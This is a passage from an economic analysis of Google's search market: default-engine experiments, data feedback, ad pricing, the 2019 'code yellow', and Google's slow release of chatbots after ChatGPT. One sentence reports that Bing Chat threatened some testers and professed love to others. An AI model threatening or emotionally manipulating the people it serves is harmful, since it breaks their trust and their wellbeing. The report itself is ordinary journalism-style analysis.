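| Active choice | 149 | Asked which engine they wanted as the default and helped them set it | About 2% |
| Paid trial | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Changed default | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later reminder | 40% |

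Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Most of these people wanted Google, or thought they did. But paying them $1 to use Bing brought its share to 31% during the trial, while $10 brought it to 64% and $25 to 74%. Many users were close to indifferent, though a minority would not give up Google even for $25.

About a third of those who switched for the trial kept Bing when the payments ended, even though the researchers asked them to choose again and showed them how to change back. They differed from the active-choice group only in having used Bing for two weeks. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said that they had got used to it. In the changed-default group, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

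Someone who tried Bing in 2015 might not have been surprised in the same way. By 2024 Bing had an AI chat feature, and participants' opinion of that feature improved more than their opinion of Bing's links.

The researchers also tested how users respond to worse results. For half of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of the organic results on every Bing page, so the worst came first. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and these participants' opinion of Bing improved much less during the trial. Afterwards, Bing's share was 3.4 points lower among them than among participants who saw the normal order. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the result is consistent with no effect or with a fall of up to 9 points. Roughly a third of people otherwise stayed with Bing, so a 3.4-point fall would mean losing about a tenth of them, and a 9-point fall more than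 a quarter.

Reversing the results also raised the click-through rate on ads by 1.9 percentage points, even though the extension was hiding most ads from half of these participants. This is the displacement in Taylor's model, and combined with a weak response from users it could make lower quality profitable. But the participants were paid to use Bing for two weeks, so the trial shows little about how many would have left partway through without the payment. In a 2020 experiment, Google also found that worse results cost it little revenue.

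### The loop from users to data and back

Many accounts of Google's position, including the court's, describe a feedback loop. More users produce more data, which Google uses to improve its results. Better results attract more users, and more users attract advertisers. Google uses the extra revenue to pay for more default placements, which bring in more users.

The data are mainly records of queries and clicks. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. One of Google's ranking systems, Navboost, uses 13 months of such records, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many. An expert for the government compared 3.7 million different search phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. These shares are roughly what one would expect if most of the phrases were rare and Google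 had about 16 times as many queries, so they may reflect Google's larger query volume rather than a separate advantage.

One of the main disputes at the trial was how much the extra data improve the results. Edward Fox, Google's computer science expert, retrained several of Google's ranking systems on about as much data as Bing has. People then rated the results for a sample of mobile queries. The drop in quality was only 2.9% of the quality gap between Google and Bing, which suggests that nearly all of the gap had other causes.

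The court gave the experiment little weight. The judge reasoned that if Google could manage with so much less data, it would have followed up the finding and saved on storage, but senior search staff had never heard of the experiment. This is not a strong objection, because a tiny improvement spread over billions of searches could easily be worth the storage. The court's better objection was that engineers had designed those systems over many years by watching what Google's users did, and retraining the finished systems on less data does not remove what the engineers had learned. An expert witness said that a proper test would have to "replay 20 years of search engine development".

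Allcott and colleagues studied Bing's records for 43,991 search terms that were new to it. They measured how the click-through rate on the top result changed as searches for a term accumulated, counting only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page first. Their formula implies that the first 5,000 searches for a term raise the rate by about 6 percentage points and the next 5,000 by only about 0.6. With all of Google's data, Bing's average rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

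Two quite different methods therefore suggest that more click data would improve Bing only slightly. Neither provides much evidence about an engine the size of DuckDuckGo, whose results would still improve quickly with more data, and the court found that small engines gain most from extra data. The shortage of data may better explain why no smaller engine caught up with Bing than why Bing did not catch up with Google.

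Allcott and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate several policies for the desktop market, which they modeled as competition between Google and Bing. The last column shows the estimated gain or loss to users in dollars.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
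| Every user is attentive and knows how good both engines are | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Making Bing the default everywhere causes such a large loss because, in the model, 34% of users are permanently inattentive and would stay with Bing even if they much preferred Google. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking users to choose avoids most of that loss and still lets them find out what Bing is like.

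In these simulations, the feedback loop in which more users provide more data, which improves search quality, adds only about 1% to each policy's effect on market share. The feedback through ad revenue looks stronger, because that revenue pays for default placements, which keep people from trying other search engines.

The simulations have wide margins of error, especially for how strongly users respond to quality. Data sharing still has a small effect when the researchers assume the strongest response their results allow. The study leaves out phones, where defaults matter more. Its participants were better educated and better paid than Americans in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually well to a $10 offer. The researchers also assume that Google would not react to any of the policies. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had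 consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

### Neeva, an engine without ads

Neeva tried to avoid the conflict between ads and results by charging users. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former senior Google executive, founded it with Vivek Raghunathan. Ramaswamy believed that the pursuit of ad revenue had damaged Google's results. Neeva opened in the United States in June 2021 at $4.95 a month, added a free basic version in 2022 and began offering AI-written answers with citations in January 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*.

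Neeva did the engineering well. It first licensed Bing's results, but by 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own systems. It had fewer than 50 employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google search competitor Neeva shuts down to focus on enterprise* (2023). It used machine learning for tasks such as correcting spelling, where Google had used its enormous record of past queries.

Finding users was harder. Ramaswamy testified that Neeva could not get onto the list of alternative engines in most major browsers, so people had to find and install it themselves. In May 2023 the founders announced that they were closing the search engine, and Snowflake, a business data company, bought the firm. They wrote in their closing post, quoted in Thurrott's *Neeva Shut Downs its Search Engine*, that persuading people to pay had been "a less difficult problem" than getting them to try a new engine.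 They also blamed the economic climate, as PYMNTS's *Google Challenger Neeva Focuses on AI With ‘No Path’ for Consumer Search* reported.

Google told the court that Neeva failed because it charged for something others gave away. Neeva also had a free version, which suggests that price was not the only reason, though that version came late and lasted only about a year. Ramaswamy had an obvious reason to blame distribution, but his account fits the experiment, in which few Google users chose Bing until they had used it, even though they already knew the name. Few people ever saw Neeva's results, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people would pay for better ones.

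### "Only a click away"

Google has long said that competition is "only a click away". For desktop users, switching takes almost that little effort. Allcott and colleagues estimated the inconvenience at less than a cent per two weeks, although they inferred this from people who had received instructions. Two obstacles mattered more: a third of users never considered switching, and many of the rest had a poor opinion of an engine they had not used. Google users expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as they were when the researchers reversed the order of the results.

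The court rejected the slogan because rivals had won so few users over the years. That alone proves little, since rivals would also have stayed small if everyone had tried them and preferred Google.

Google argued that its rivals stayed small largely because it had the better product, and that people sought it out on Windows and Firefox even when another engine was the default. Microsoft had been slow to see the importance of phones, and the court agreed that Google's contracts did not cause the delay. A 2021 Apple study found Google's results more relevant than Bing's everywhere except in Safari on desktop computers, with the largest lead on phones.

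The simulations support much of Google's case. If users were attentive and fully informed, Google would still have about three-quarters of desktop searches. But Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, and Google would have more reason to worry about losing users if its results got worse.

The court nevertheless found that Google's contracts helped keep other engines from improving. Microsoft could not expect to make Bing the default search engine on phones, so it had little reason to spend more on mobile search. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he would invest more if Bing had "some mobile share".

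## What the evidence shows about Google's search quality, 2015 to 2024

In 2020 Google tested how much revenue it would lose if its search results got worse. For about three months it weakened important parts of its ranking system, including Navboost and the part that handles synonyms, enough to lower quality by one point on an internal scale based on human raters' scores. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower quality by about half a point. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66 to 0.99% during the test, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

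At the 2021 level of ad revenue, more than $146 billion, that would be a loss of roughly $1.0 to $1.4 billion a year. If maintaining one point of quality cost Google more than that, a firm interested only in profit would let quality fall, however much users missed it. But the experiment can't show whether Google was already holding quality back, because a small cut could lose little revenue either way. An engine already at the most profitable level of quality would lose little because, in the economic models, revenue is nearly flat around its peak. An engine doing its best for users would also lose little if they rarely noticed a decline.

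Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much people mind worse results. Most queries carry no ads, so worse answers to them would reduce revenue only if people also took their shopping searches elsewhere. On pages with ads, some people who can't find what they want in the organic results will click an ad, as they did when Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's results. Google may therefore have lost more searches than the fall in revenue suggests.

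The court treated the experiment as direct evidence of monopoly power, writing that Google "would not lose search revenue" from a significant cut in quality. That overstates its own finding of a loss of nearly 1%. The court also relied on Google's admission that, when changing its search engine, it does not consider whether users will go to specific rivals. In the same document, Google acknowledged that users would look elsewhere if it failed to meet their needs. The court included this acknowledgment in its findings of fact but left it out of this argument. Even so, a firm with close rivals would probably expect to lose much more than 1% of its revenue after damaging its main product this badly.

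### What a three-month test can miss

Nayak warned against extending the result to larger declines in quality. If Google made search much worse, he said, it might at some point begin to lose far more traffic. Users might not notice a drop of one point, even if a drop of five would drive them away.

Time is the other problem. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that a change rarely helps in a short test and hurts in the long run, or the reverse. However, they named changes to the quality or relevance of content as one of the main exceptions. Three of the published examples come from Facebook and YouTube:

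| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users | Activity higher after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent on the site fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |

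Bing once made its own results worse on purpose. People reworded their queries more to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Someone looking only at the number of searches in the first few weeks might have taken the extra searches as a sign that people liked Bing more.

The experts roughly estimated that on social media, half of a ranking change's eventual effect on the number of daily users appears within about a month. If Google's users reacted at that pace, and half of the remaining effect appeared in each following month, the average over three months would capture about 58% of the eventual loss. A measured fall of 0.66 to 0.99% would then end up at 1.1 to 1.7%. Search habits may change more slowly. In a test of ad load at the music service Pandora, some effects more than doubled between two months and a year. Doubling Google's measured fall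 would still give a loss of no more than 2%.

A three-month experiment also can't measure the risk that Google would lose its contracts after a lasting decline in search quality. Apple had turned Bing down partly because of Bing's quality, so if Google fell to Bing's level on phones, Apple might drop Google before users complained.

### Ads that teach people to ignore ads

Google already knew from its work on ads that short tests could mislead. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of its search ads group described how they measured "ads blindness", the learned habit of ignoring ads. Google's auction formula tries to account for this habit. Good ads instead make people more likely to click.

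This is hard to measure because a group that sees more ads will usually click on more of them, whatever its members have learned. The researchers therefore showed two groups different versions of the page, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

That method gives results only after the test ends. To follow the change as it happened, they also picked a new group of users at random each day and showed them the new version for that day only. They compared these users with people who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups saw the same version that day, so only their past experience differed.

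Suppose a search engine doubles the number of ads on a page and clicks rise by 20% in the first week. If people then become 25% less likely to click on any ad, clicks fall to 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90 of their original level. The change would look like a success in a one-week test, even though it annoyed users and eventually cut revenue by a tenth.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on which this account is based, found that ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages the ads led to. Google used the findings in 2011 to make its auction account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also used them to cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues reported that the mobile cut benefited both users and the business.

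Google built a way to measure harm that appeared only after months, and it gave up immediate revenue because of what it found. This is good evidence that it did not put as many ads on the page as it could. But the studies measured people's willingness to click on ads. They gave Google a reason to remove ads that would reduce future ad clicks, which is a narrower aim than giving people the best page. They would not have detected irritation among users who kept clicking, or a decline in the organic results.

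### Whether people dislike search ads

More ads do not always make a search engine worse for its users. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied a two-month experiment on 3.3 million American users of a large, unnamed search engine. For half of the users, the engine moved about 17% of the ads above the organic results to a less visible side column, according to Stanford GSB's *What people really think about search engine ads*. The other half saw the usual page.

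People who saw the usual page, with its more prominent ads, clicked on 4.2% more ads and 0.8% fewer organic results. They also made about 2.5% more searches and came back to the engine more often, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended. This suggests that, unlike in Bing's experiment, they weren't searching more because they were struggling to find things. The effect was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival engine, who could presumably have left most easily.

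Sahni and Zhang suggest that ads show users relevant sites that the organic results miss. Ranking systems depend partly on links from other sites. A new business has few of these, even if it is exactly what someone is looking for, but it can buy an ad. The more prominent ads raised traffic to the newest tenth of websites by 10%, and their effect on use of the engine was largest in states where many local businesses had recently set up websites.

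The two pages differed only slightly, though. The average page had about one ad above the organic results, and the experiment reduced that to 0.83. A fifth or sixth ad may do much less good than the first. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, tested a wider range on more than five million users of an Android app store in Asia. Over 66 days, some users saw one ad above their search results and others saw up to six.

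Showing six ads brought in 43% more revenue per user than showing one. However, people installed up to 5% fewer apps through search and made up to 3% more searches, probably because they had to look harder. Daily use of the store fell by up to 2.2% and was trending downward among people who saw four or more ads. For queries where ads rarely led to an installation, the extra ads brought in no more revenue.

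An app store differs from a web search engine, and its users may have had fewer alternatives. Still, the two experiments together suggest that the first relevant ad can help users and that adding more ads eventually hurts them. The number of ads on Google's pages is therefore a poor measure of quality unless one also knows how relevant they were and what they displaced.

### Raising the price of a click

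Google could also earn more by charging advertisers more per click, without changing much of what users saw. Its staff called the settings that raised these prices "pricing knobs", and the court described three of them.

The first is squashing, which raises the estimated click-through rate of the ad in second place. In the earlier auction example, advertiser A's score of 0.20 meant that B paid $2.00 a click. If Google treats A's click-through rate as 6% instead of 5%, A's score becomes 0.24 and B pays $2.40, which is 20% more, even though B still comes first and nobody has changed a bid.

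Google said it introduced squashing mainly to give smaller advertisers a chance. The court didn't accept this, because Google kept showing the same ads on about 95% of queries and judged the change by whether it increased revenue.

Google at first gave advertisers extra links and text in their ads for free, then charged for them through format pricing. By 2019, format pricing produced about a fifth of the revenue from text ads per thousand queries. That year Google replaced it with a more lucrative auction that occasionally swaps the scores of the top two advertisers at random. To be sure of first place, an advertiser has to bid far above the runner-up. In tests before the launch, the price of the top ad rose by 5.9% on computers and tablets and by 4.9% on phones, excluding searches for a particular website.

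Google tested how large a price increase advertisers would accept. In a 2017 study called "Gamma Yellow", it charged 15% of advertisers much more for ad formats for six weeks. About half of the initial revenue gain remained after those advertisers adjusted their bids. Later price increases were often between 5% and 15%. One document described a 10% increase as "safe" because prices normally moved about that much from week to week. When Google asked advertisers why their costs had changed, 85% of the reasons they gave were their own decisions, their competitors or the season.

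Google argued that its ads had improved, so advertisers were getting more for their money. Its expert pointed out that the click-through rate on ads had risen from 10% in 2011 to more than 30% in 2021. The court accepted that better ads might explain the rise, but so could the growth of online shopping and mobile phones over the same years. In its own documents, Google described the changes as attempts to close the gap between what an ad cost and what it was worth to the advertiser. In one of them, staff admitted they had "no way to say what formats should cost".

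The pricing record shows that Google had power over advertisers, but it doesn't show that Google gave users worse results. A firm that can raise its prices has less need to get more paid clicks from each page. But each price increase also raises the revenue Google loses when better organic results displace a paid click. The random swaps affect users directly, though only slightly, by sometimes putting the lower-scoring ad first.

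### The "code yellow" of 2019

Google has long kept its search engineers separate from the people who sell ads. That separation came under strain in February 2019, when Google feared it would miss its quarterly search revenue target and declared a "code yellow", its term for an internal emergency. It reassigned engineers from search and the Chrome browser for seven weeks to find out why query growth had slowed, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

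The slowdown may have had little to do with the quality of results. Darin Fisher told Ben Gomes, the head of search, in an email that he suspected Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 had caused it. People who bought a new computer over the holidays got Edge, with Bing as its default search engine.

The next day, in an email headed *Getting ridiculous* (released in 2023), Gomes wrote that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it reasonable for his team to want more users and queries, but said that search was becoming more involved with ads than was good for "the product and company". He wanted more attention to privacy, innovation and keeping users in the long run. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reported that he ended by saying he worried growth was all they were thinking about.

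In May, Jerry Dischler, a senior ads executive, wrote in another email that the ads side wanted to reverse a sudden loss of revenue in the third quarter of 2018, which had come from a fall in queries. It was "neutral to mechanism", meaning it had no preference about how this was done. Experiments were already running in Chrome and in search.

People use a good search engine more, so the ads team's interest in more queries could have coincided with users' interests. But queries also go up when the first search fails, as they did at Bing and in the app store. A team ordered to raise the number of queries by any means could easily drift towards changes that made people search twice.

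Whether this happened is disputed. *In Response To Google*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, defended his suggestion that a ranking update in March 2019 had undone earlier protections against spam. Google called this "baseless speculation" and said that it had designed the update, like all such updates, to improve results. The update came only weeks after the emergency began, which is suggestive, but Google updates its ranking regularly. Gomes thought that his team had "kept a good distance". The emails are good evidence of pressure on the search team, but they don't connect that pressure to a particular change in ranking.

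The evidence is clearer that Google met its revenue targets by other means. The court described code yellows whose top priority was to raise revenue through ad pricing, and found that Google had raised format prices at least once for that purpose.

### Worse ranking or a worse web

People who complain that Google has declined usually mean that they see more junk in its results. Google may have become worse at ranking the same pages, or it may rank pages as well as ever while the web contains more junk. These explanations are hard to separate because publishers write pages to suit the ranking system. For example, if the system favors long, detailed reviews, some publishers will soon write them about products they have never used.

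*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure whether search results are getting worse. It tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Many of the pages had affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something through them.

Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. The researchers also ran a simple search system over a large collection of web pages, and it returned less of this heavily optimised material than the commercial engines did. Such material was therefore overrepresented in the commercial results, either because the engines favoured it or because its publishers had learned how to rank highly. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text.

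The persistence of affiliate spam does not show that Google allowed it in order to sell ads. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo all had the problem, although DuckDuckGo takes its results from Bing and all three carry ads. Economic models suggest reasons for an engine both to tolerate the spam and to fight it. In Taylor's model, weak reviews might send more people to the ads. In White's model, an engine would want to leave out free links such as affiliate pages, which lead readers to a shop without paying Google anything. An engine protecting its ad revenue would therefore have some reason to fight affiliate spam, so it seems at least as likely that the spam persisted because the engines were struggling to remove it.

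The study covered only product searches, where publishers have an unusually strong reason to cheat. It ran for a year, which is too short to show whether results had become worse since 2015. It supports the complaint that product searches returned a lot of poor material, but not the broader claim that Google as a whole had declined.

### What Google went on improving

Google kept spending on better results even if worse ones cost it little. It introduced RankBrain in 2015 and BERT in 2019, two machine-learning systems that interpret queries so that a page can rank well without containing the exact words. The court listed both among the innovations behind Google's lead in quality.

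Google also worked on speed after finding in 2017 that it had fallen behind. For certain popular queries, its page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time. Bing was about 300 milliseconds faster, and its first result arrived sooner in 98% of cases. Google started Project Folly to reduce the delay, and the court called it a success. The episode fits inertia fairly well, since Google had let an important part of its service slip. But Google also noticed and fixed the problem when few people were leaving for Bing.

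The government argued that Google improved its search engine mainly when it felt threatened. After European regulators made Google offer Android users a choice of search engines, the company responded with an investment campaign called "Go Big in Europe". The government also cited employee complaints, a period when Google's index stopped growing and then shrank, and Google's spending of seven times as much on default placements as on research and development.

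The court was not persuaded. It called the European campaign a single episode and found little evidence that Google had held back new technology or invested less than others in the industry. It did not treat this as evidence against monopoly, because a dominant firm can use innovation to keep rivals away. That is reasonable, but it means that both neglect and steady improvement are consistent with monopoly power. Search quality alone therefore can't show whether Google was complacent, so one has to look at how it responded when a rival offered something new. The court found one clear case of such a response, when Google launched its chatbot, Bard, after Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used the technology behind ChatGPT.

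## ChatGPT's arrival and Google's response, 2017 to 2023

Google researchers invented the transformer, the technology behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017. A transformer is a type of neural network that interprets each word in a text using the words around it. Modern language models are transformers trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, which they do well enough to write whole answers.

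Google first used transformers to improve search. A Google executive testified that they help the search engine determine whether someone who types "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets" wants an apartment, a vacuum cleaner or a pet. In an interview that PPC Land covered in April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited two transformer systems, BERT and MUM, with some of the biggest improvements in search quality during the period.

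Google's researchers also built chatbots. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that many employees stuck at home during the pandemic had enjoyed chatting over lunch with one called Meena. Kantrowitz wrote in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that a later one, LaMDA, was as good as ChatGPT or perhaps better. The public could try only a limited version, AI Test Kitchen, which Google presented in May 2022.

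### Ten weeks from ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI, a Microsoft-backed company much smaller than Google, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had more than 100 million active users in January 2023, according to *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, by the chip analysts Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad (2023).

In December, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Dean answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo reported that they also said start-ups had less to lose from mistakes. Yet Google was reportedly in a "code red" that month, and Pichai was reassigning departments to work on AI, according to ITPro.

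Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). The next day Microsoft presented Bing Chat, which combined a newer OpenAI model with Bing's index of the web. In *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, Thompson doubted that the timing was a coincidence and said he would have preferred an actual product to an announcement. Google gave the public limited access to Bard more than a month after Microsoft opened Bing Chat (Fortune, 2023).

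In a promotional video for its launch, Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and the error cost Alphabet $100 billion in market value, as Inquirer Business reported in *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023). Bing Chat reportedly threatened some testers and told others it loved them, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

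The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered generative AI a clear case of competition improving search, and found that Google had brought forward Bard's public pilot. Competition clearly made Google move faster, but its effect on search quality is less certain because Bard was a separate product. In March 2023 Google's leaders were still presenting Bard to sceptical employees as an AI companion, not as search, according to Mollman (2023). Generated answers reached Google's main results page later, as AI Overviews.

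### Whether a monopolist should wait

The replacement effect comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a new entrant would. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist under threat may have more to lose than the entrant has to gain, and so more reason to act first.

Both arguments fit in one invented example. A firm's old product earns 100, and a new product would earn 60 in its place.

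| What happens | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches it and keeps the entrant out | 60 | 0 |
| The entrant launches it and the incumbent does not | 30 | 20 |

Without a threat of entry, launching would cost the incumbent 40, so it waits, even though an outsider able to take the whole market would gain 60. If entry is certain, the incumbent earns 60 if it launches and 30 if it doesn't, so launching is worth 30 to it. Entry is worth only 20 to the entrant. If both needed the same patent or team of engineers, the incumbent would outbid its rival. It can afford to because one firm alone earns 60, while two competing firms earn only 50 between them.

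Usually the incumbent can't be sure that anyone will enter. If the chance of entry is p, waiting earns 100 − 70p on average, which is more than 60 until p reaches about 57%. A firm could therefore rationally hold back a finished product for years, then rush to release it once a rival's entry looked likely.

Gilbert and Newbery were writing about patents, which can let the first firm to get one shut the others out. Google was in a weaker position because it had published the transformer, and OpenAI had built its models on it. Releasing LaMDA in 2021 might not have kept anyone out, so the 60 in the example may never have been available to Google. By February 2023 it was too late to pre-empt anybody, but Google also had less reason to hold back, since a rival could take the profits that waiting was supposed to protect.

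Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) offers an explanation that doesn't require the incumbent to calculate any of this. A disruptive product, in Christensen's sense, starts out worse by the standards an established firm's main customers care about. It appeals to other customers or suits other uses, and earns lower margins. The established firm sensibly keeps improving what its customers already buy. By the time the new product is good enough for those customers too, a newcomer has a long lead.

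Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, applied the book to Google. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes his argument that Google doesn't really want to answer every question outright, because people would then have less need to click around the web and search again. This argument is closer to Arrow than to Christensen, since it assumes that Google could see what a good answer would cost it.

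### Why LaMDA stayed inside Google

The best evidence that Google was protecting its ads is a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Executives reportedly feared that a chatbot would damage both the search ad business and the company's reputation. This secondhand account is much weaker evidence than the internal documents on Google's ad pricing, and either fear alone could have led to the same decision.

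Google shows no ads on four-fifths of queries, so it would have lost no revenue directly if people had taken their questions about history or chemistry to its chatbot, LaMDA. The danger was that they would get used to asking LaMDA about hotels and insurance as well, which are searches where Google does sell ads.

Google's insiders mostly give a different reason: the chatbots made too many mistakes. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz that leaders always considered public relations and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had started producing Nazi content overnight. Pichai said in 2026 that the internal version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic". LaMDA had already embarrassed the company in 2022, when an engineer published a conversation in which it claimed to have feelings. Google fired him, according to Fortune (2023).

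In Dean's account, which is the most specific, Google's researchers held chatbots to the same standard as search, which was to give the right answer every time if possible. The chatbots fell far short of this. They made things up and sometimes said offensive things. A search engine is also partly protected from blame because an error in the top link is another website's mistake, whereas a wrong answer from LaMDA would have been Google's own.

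These witnesses agree, but they were all Google people describing their own company, and it is easy for a company to admit to high standards. Sergey Brin, the co-founder, who had returned to work on Google's AI, gave a less flattering account in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025). He told an audience at Stanford that the company "for sure messed up". He said it had been too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and had not taken the transformer seriously enough or invested enough in computing power for larger models.

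The second admission is about organisation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, told Dwarkesh Patel that at Google Brain, the research group, each person had roughly one credit's worth of chips, which they could pool with colleagues'. He liked this because researchers had no reason to defend a failing project to keep its chips. But a very large model needs many people's chips at once, and he said groups sometimes built the same thing several times. Google later ran Gemini, Bard's successor, mostly from the top down. Microsoft had concentrated its resources earlier. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Thompson it had stopped some of its own AI projects because spreading talent and computing power thinly across competing efforts did little good.

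Poor allocation of chips doesn't explain why Google held back a chatbot that its staff were already using, though it might explain why the company's models were smaller than they could have been.

Christensen also gets support from Dean's further admission that Google hadn't appreciated how useful chatbots would be for things nobody asks of a search engine, such as drafting a note to the vet or summarising a text. If people had used LaMDA mainly for those tasks, it would have added to Google's business and displaced little of it. Google may have overestimated how much launching would hurt its business because it saw the chatbot as a worse kind of search. Pichai's examples of what transformers did for Google, BERT and MUM, are also the kind of improvement to an existing product that Christensen expected established firms to be good at.

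The timing seems to support the replacement effect, though it may not settle the matter. For years, Google considered LaMDA too unreliable to release. Then, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, it announced Bard, which used a smaller version of LaMDA and made a mistake in its advertisement. Ten weeks is too short to fix a language model's tendency to produce false statements, but the competition had changed. Nemade is convinced that Google would otherwise have kept the technology unreleased.

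But a company that sincerely feared errors might have behaved in the same way. More than 100 million people used ChatGPT despite its mistakes, so Google had learned that the public was more forgiving than the company had expected. Waiting had also become riskier, which made the risk of errors more worth taking. Most likely, fear of errors kept LaMDA inside Google, and without a serious rival, the company lost little by being cautious. Concern for ad revenue probably contributed too, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

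### What an answer cost in 2023

Generated answers also cost more than lists of links, because a language model does a large calculation for every word it produces, while an ordinary search mostly looks things up in the engine's index.

In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Morgan Stanley estimated that a Google search cost about a fifth of a cent, which would put an exchange at about two cents. That is close to the figure Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given for a whole ChatGPT conversation.

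Analysts' estimates of the total bill for Google seem to disagree wildly. Morgan Stanley projected $6 billion a year if a chatbot answered half of Google's queries in 50 words each. *Peeling The Onion’s Layers* (2023), also by Patel and Ahmad, arrived at $36 billion if Google put ChatGPT unchanged into every search. Most of the difference comes from the number of answers:

| | Morgan Stanley | Patel and Ahmad |
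|---|---|---|
| Google searches per year | 3.3 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Share with a generated answer | Half | All |
| Added cost per year | $6 billion | $36 billion |
| Added cost per answer | 0.36 cents | 0.36 cents |

The number of searches in the second column is based on the 320,000 queries a second given in *The High Cost of Serving LLMs*, which reports the same estimate. The two forecasts imply the same cost per answer, well below Hennessy's.

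Google could have afforded this cost. Its search revenue in 2022 was about $162 billion, or 4.9 cents per query using Morgan Stanley's count of queries and 1.6 cents using the higher count. An extra 0.36 cents per query would have taken 7% of that revenue in the first case and 22% in the second. In the second case, operating income would have fallen from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion. But Google didn't need to generate an answer for every search, especially when someone only wanted to find Wikipedia. The same analysts' firm thought that Google could add a ChatGPT-style service for about $3 billion with its own chips and other savings.

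Cost was a good reason not to put a chatbot into every search in 2022, but a poor reason not to offer one separately. Patel and Ahmad estimated that ChatGPT cost about $700,000 a day to run, or some $256 million a year, less than half a percent of Alphabet's 2022 profit. Google could also have limited the number of users, as it later did with Bard, or charged a subscription, as OpenAI soon did at $20 a month.

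Hennessy expected the cost to be "a couple year problem at worst", and he was about right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites two estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance has been falling. The first is between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The second, based on the cost of getting a correct answer on two sets of mathematics problems, is about 25-fold a year for one set and 3-fold for the other. Even at 3-fold a year, 0.36 cents would fall to about 0.01 cents in three years, roughly a twentieth of Morgan Stanley's figure for an ordinary search.

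That price is for a 2023 answer, though, and Google now uses far better models. It keeps the cost down partly by using its smaller Flash models, which Pichai described as about 90% as capable as the larger ones and much faster. Even so, Google's yearly capital spending has risen from $30 billion to a planned $175 billion or more in 2026, mostly for AI, although much of that computing power serves other products and cloud customers.

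### Nadella's bet on thinner margins

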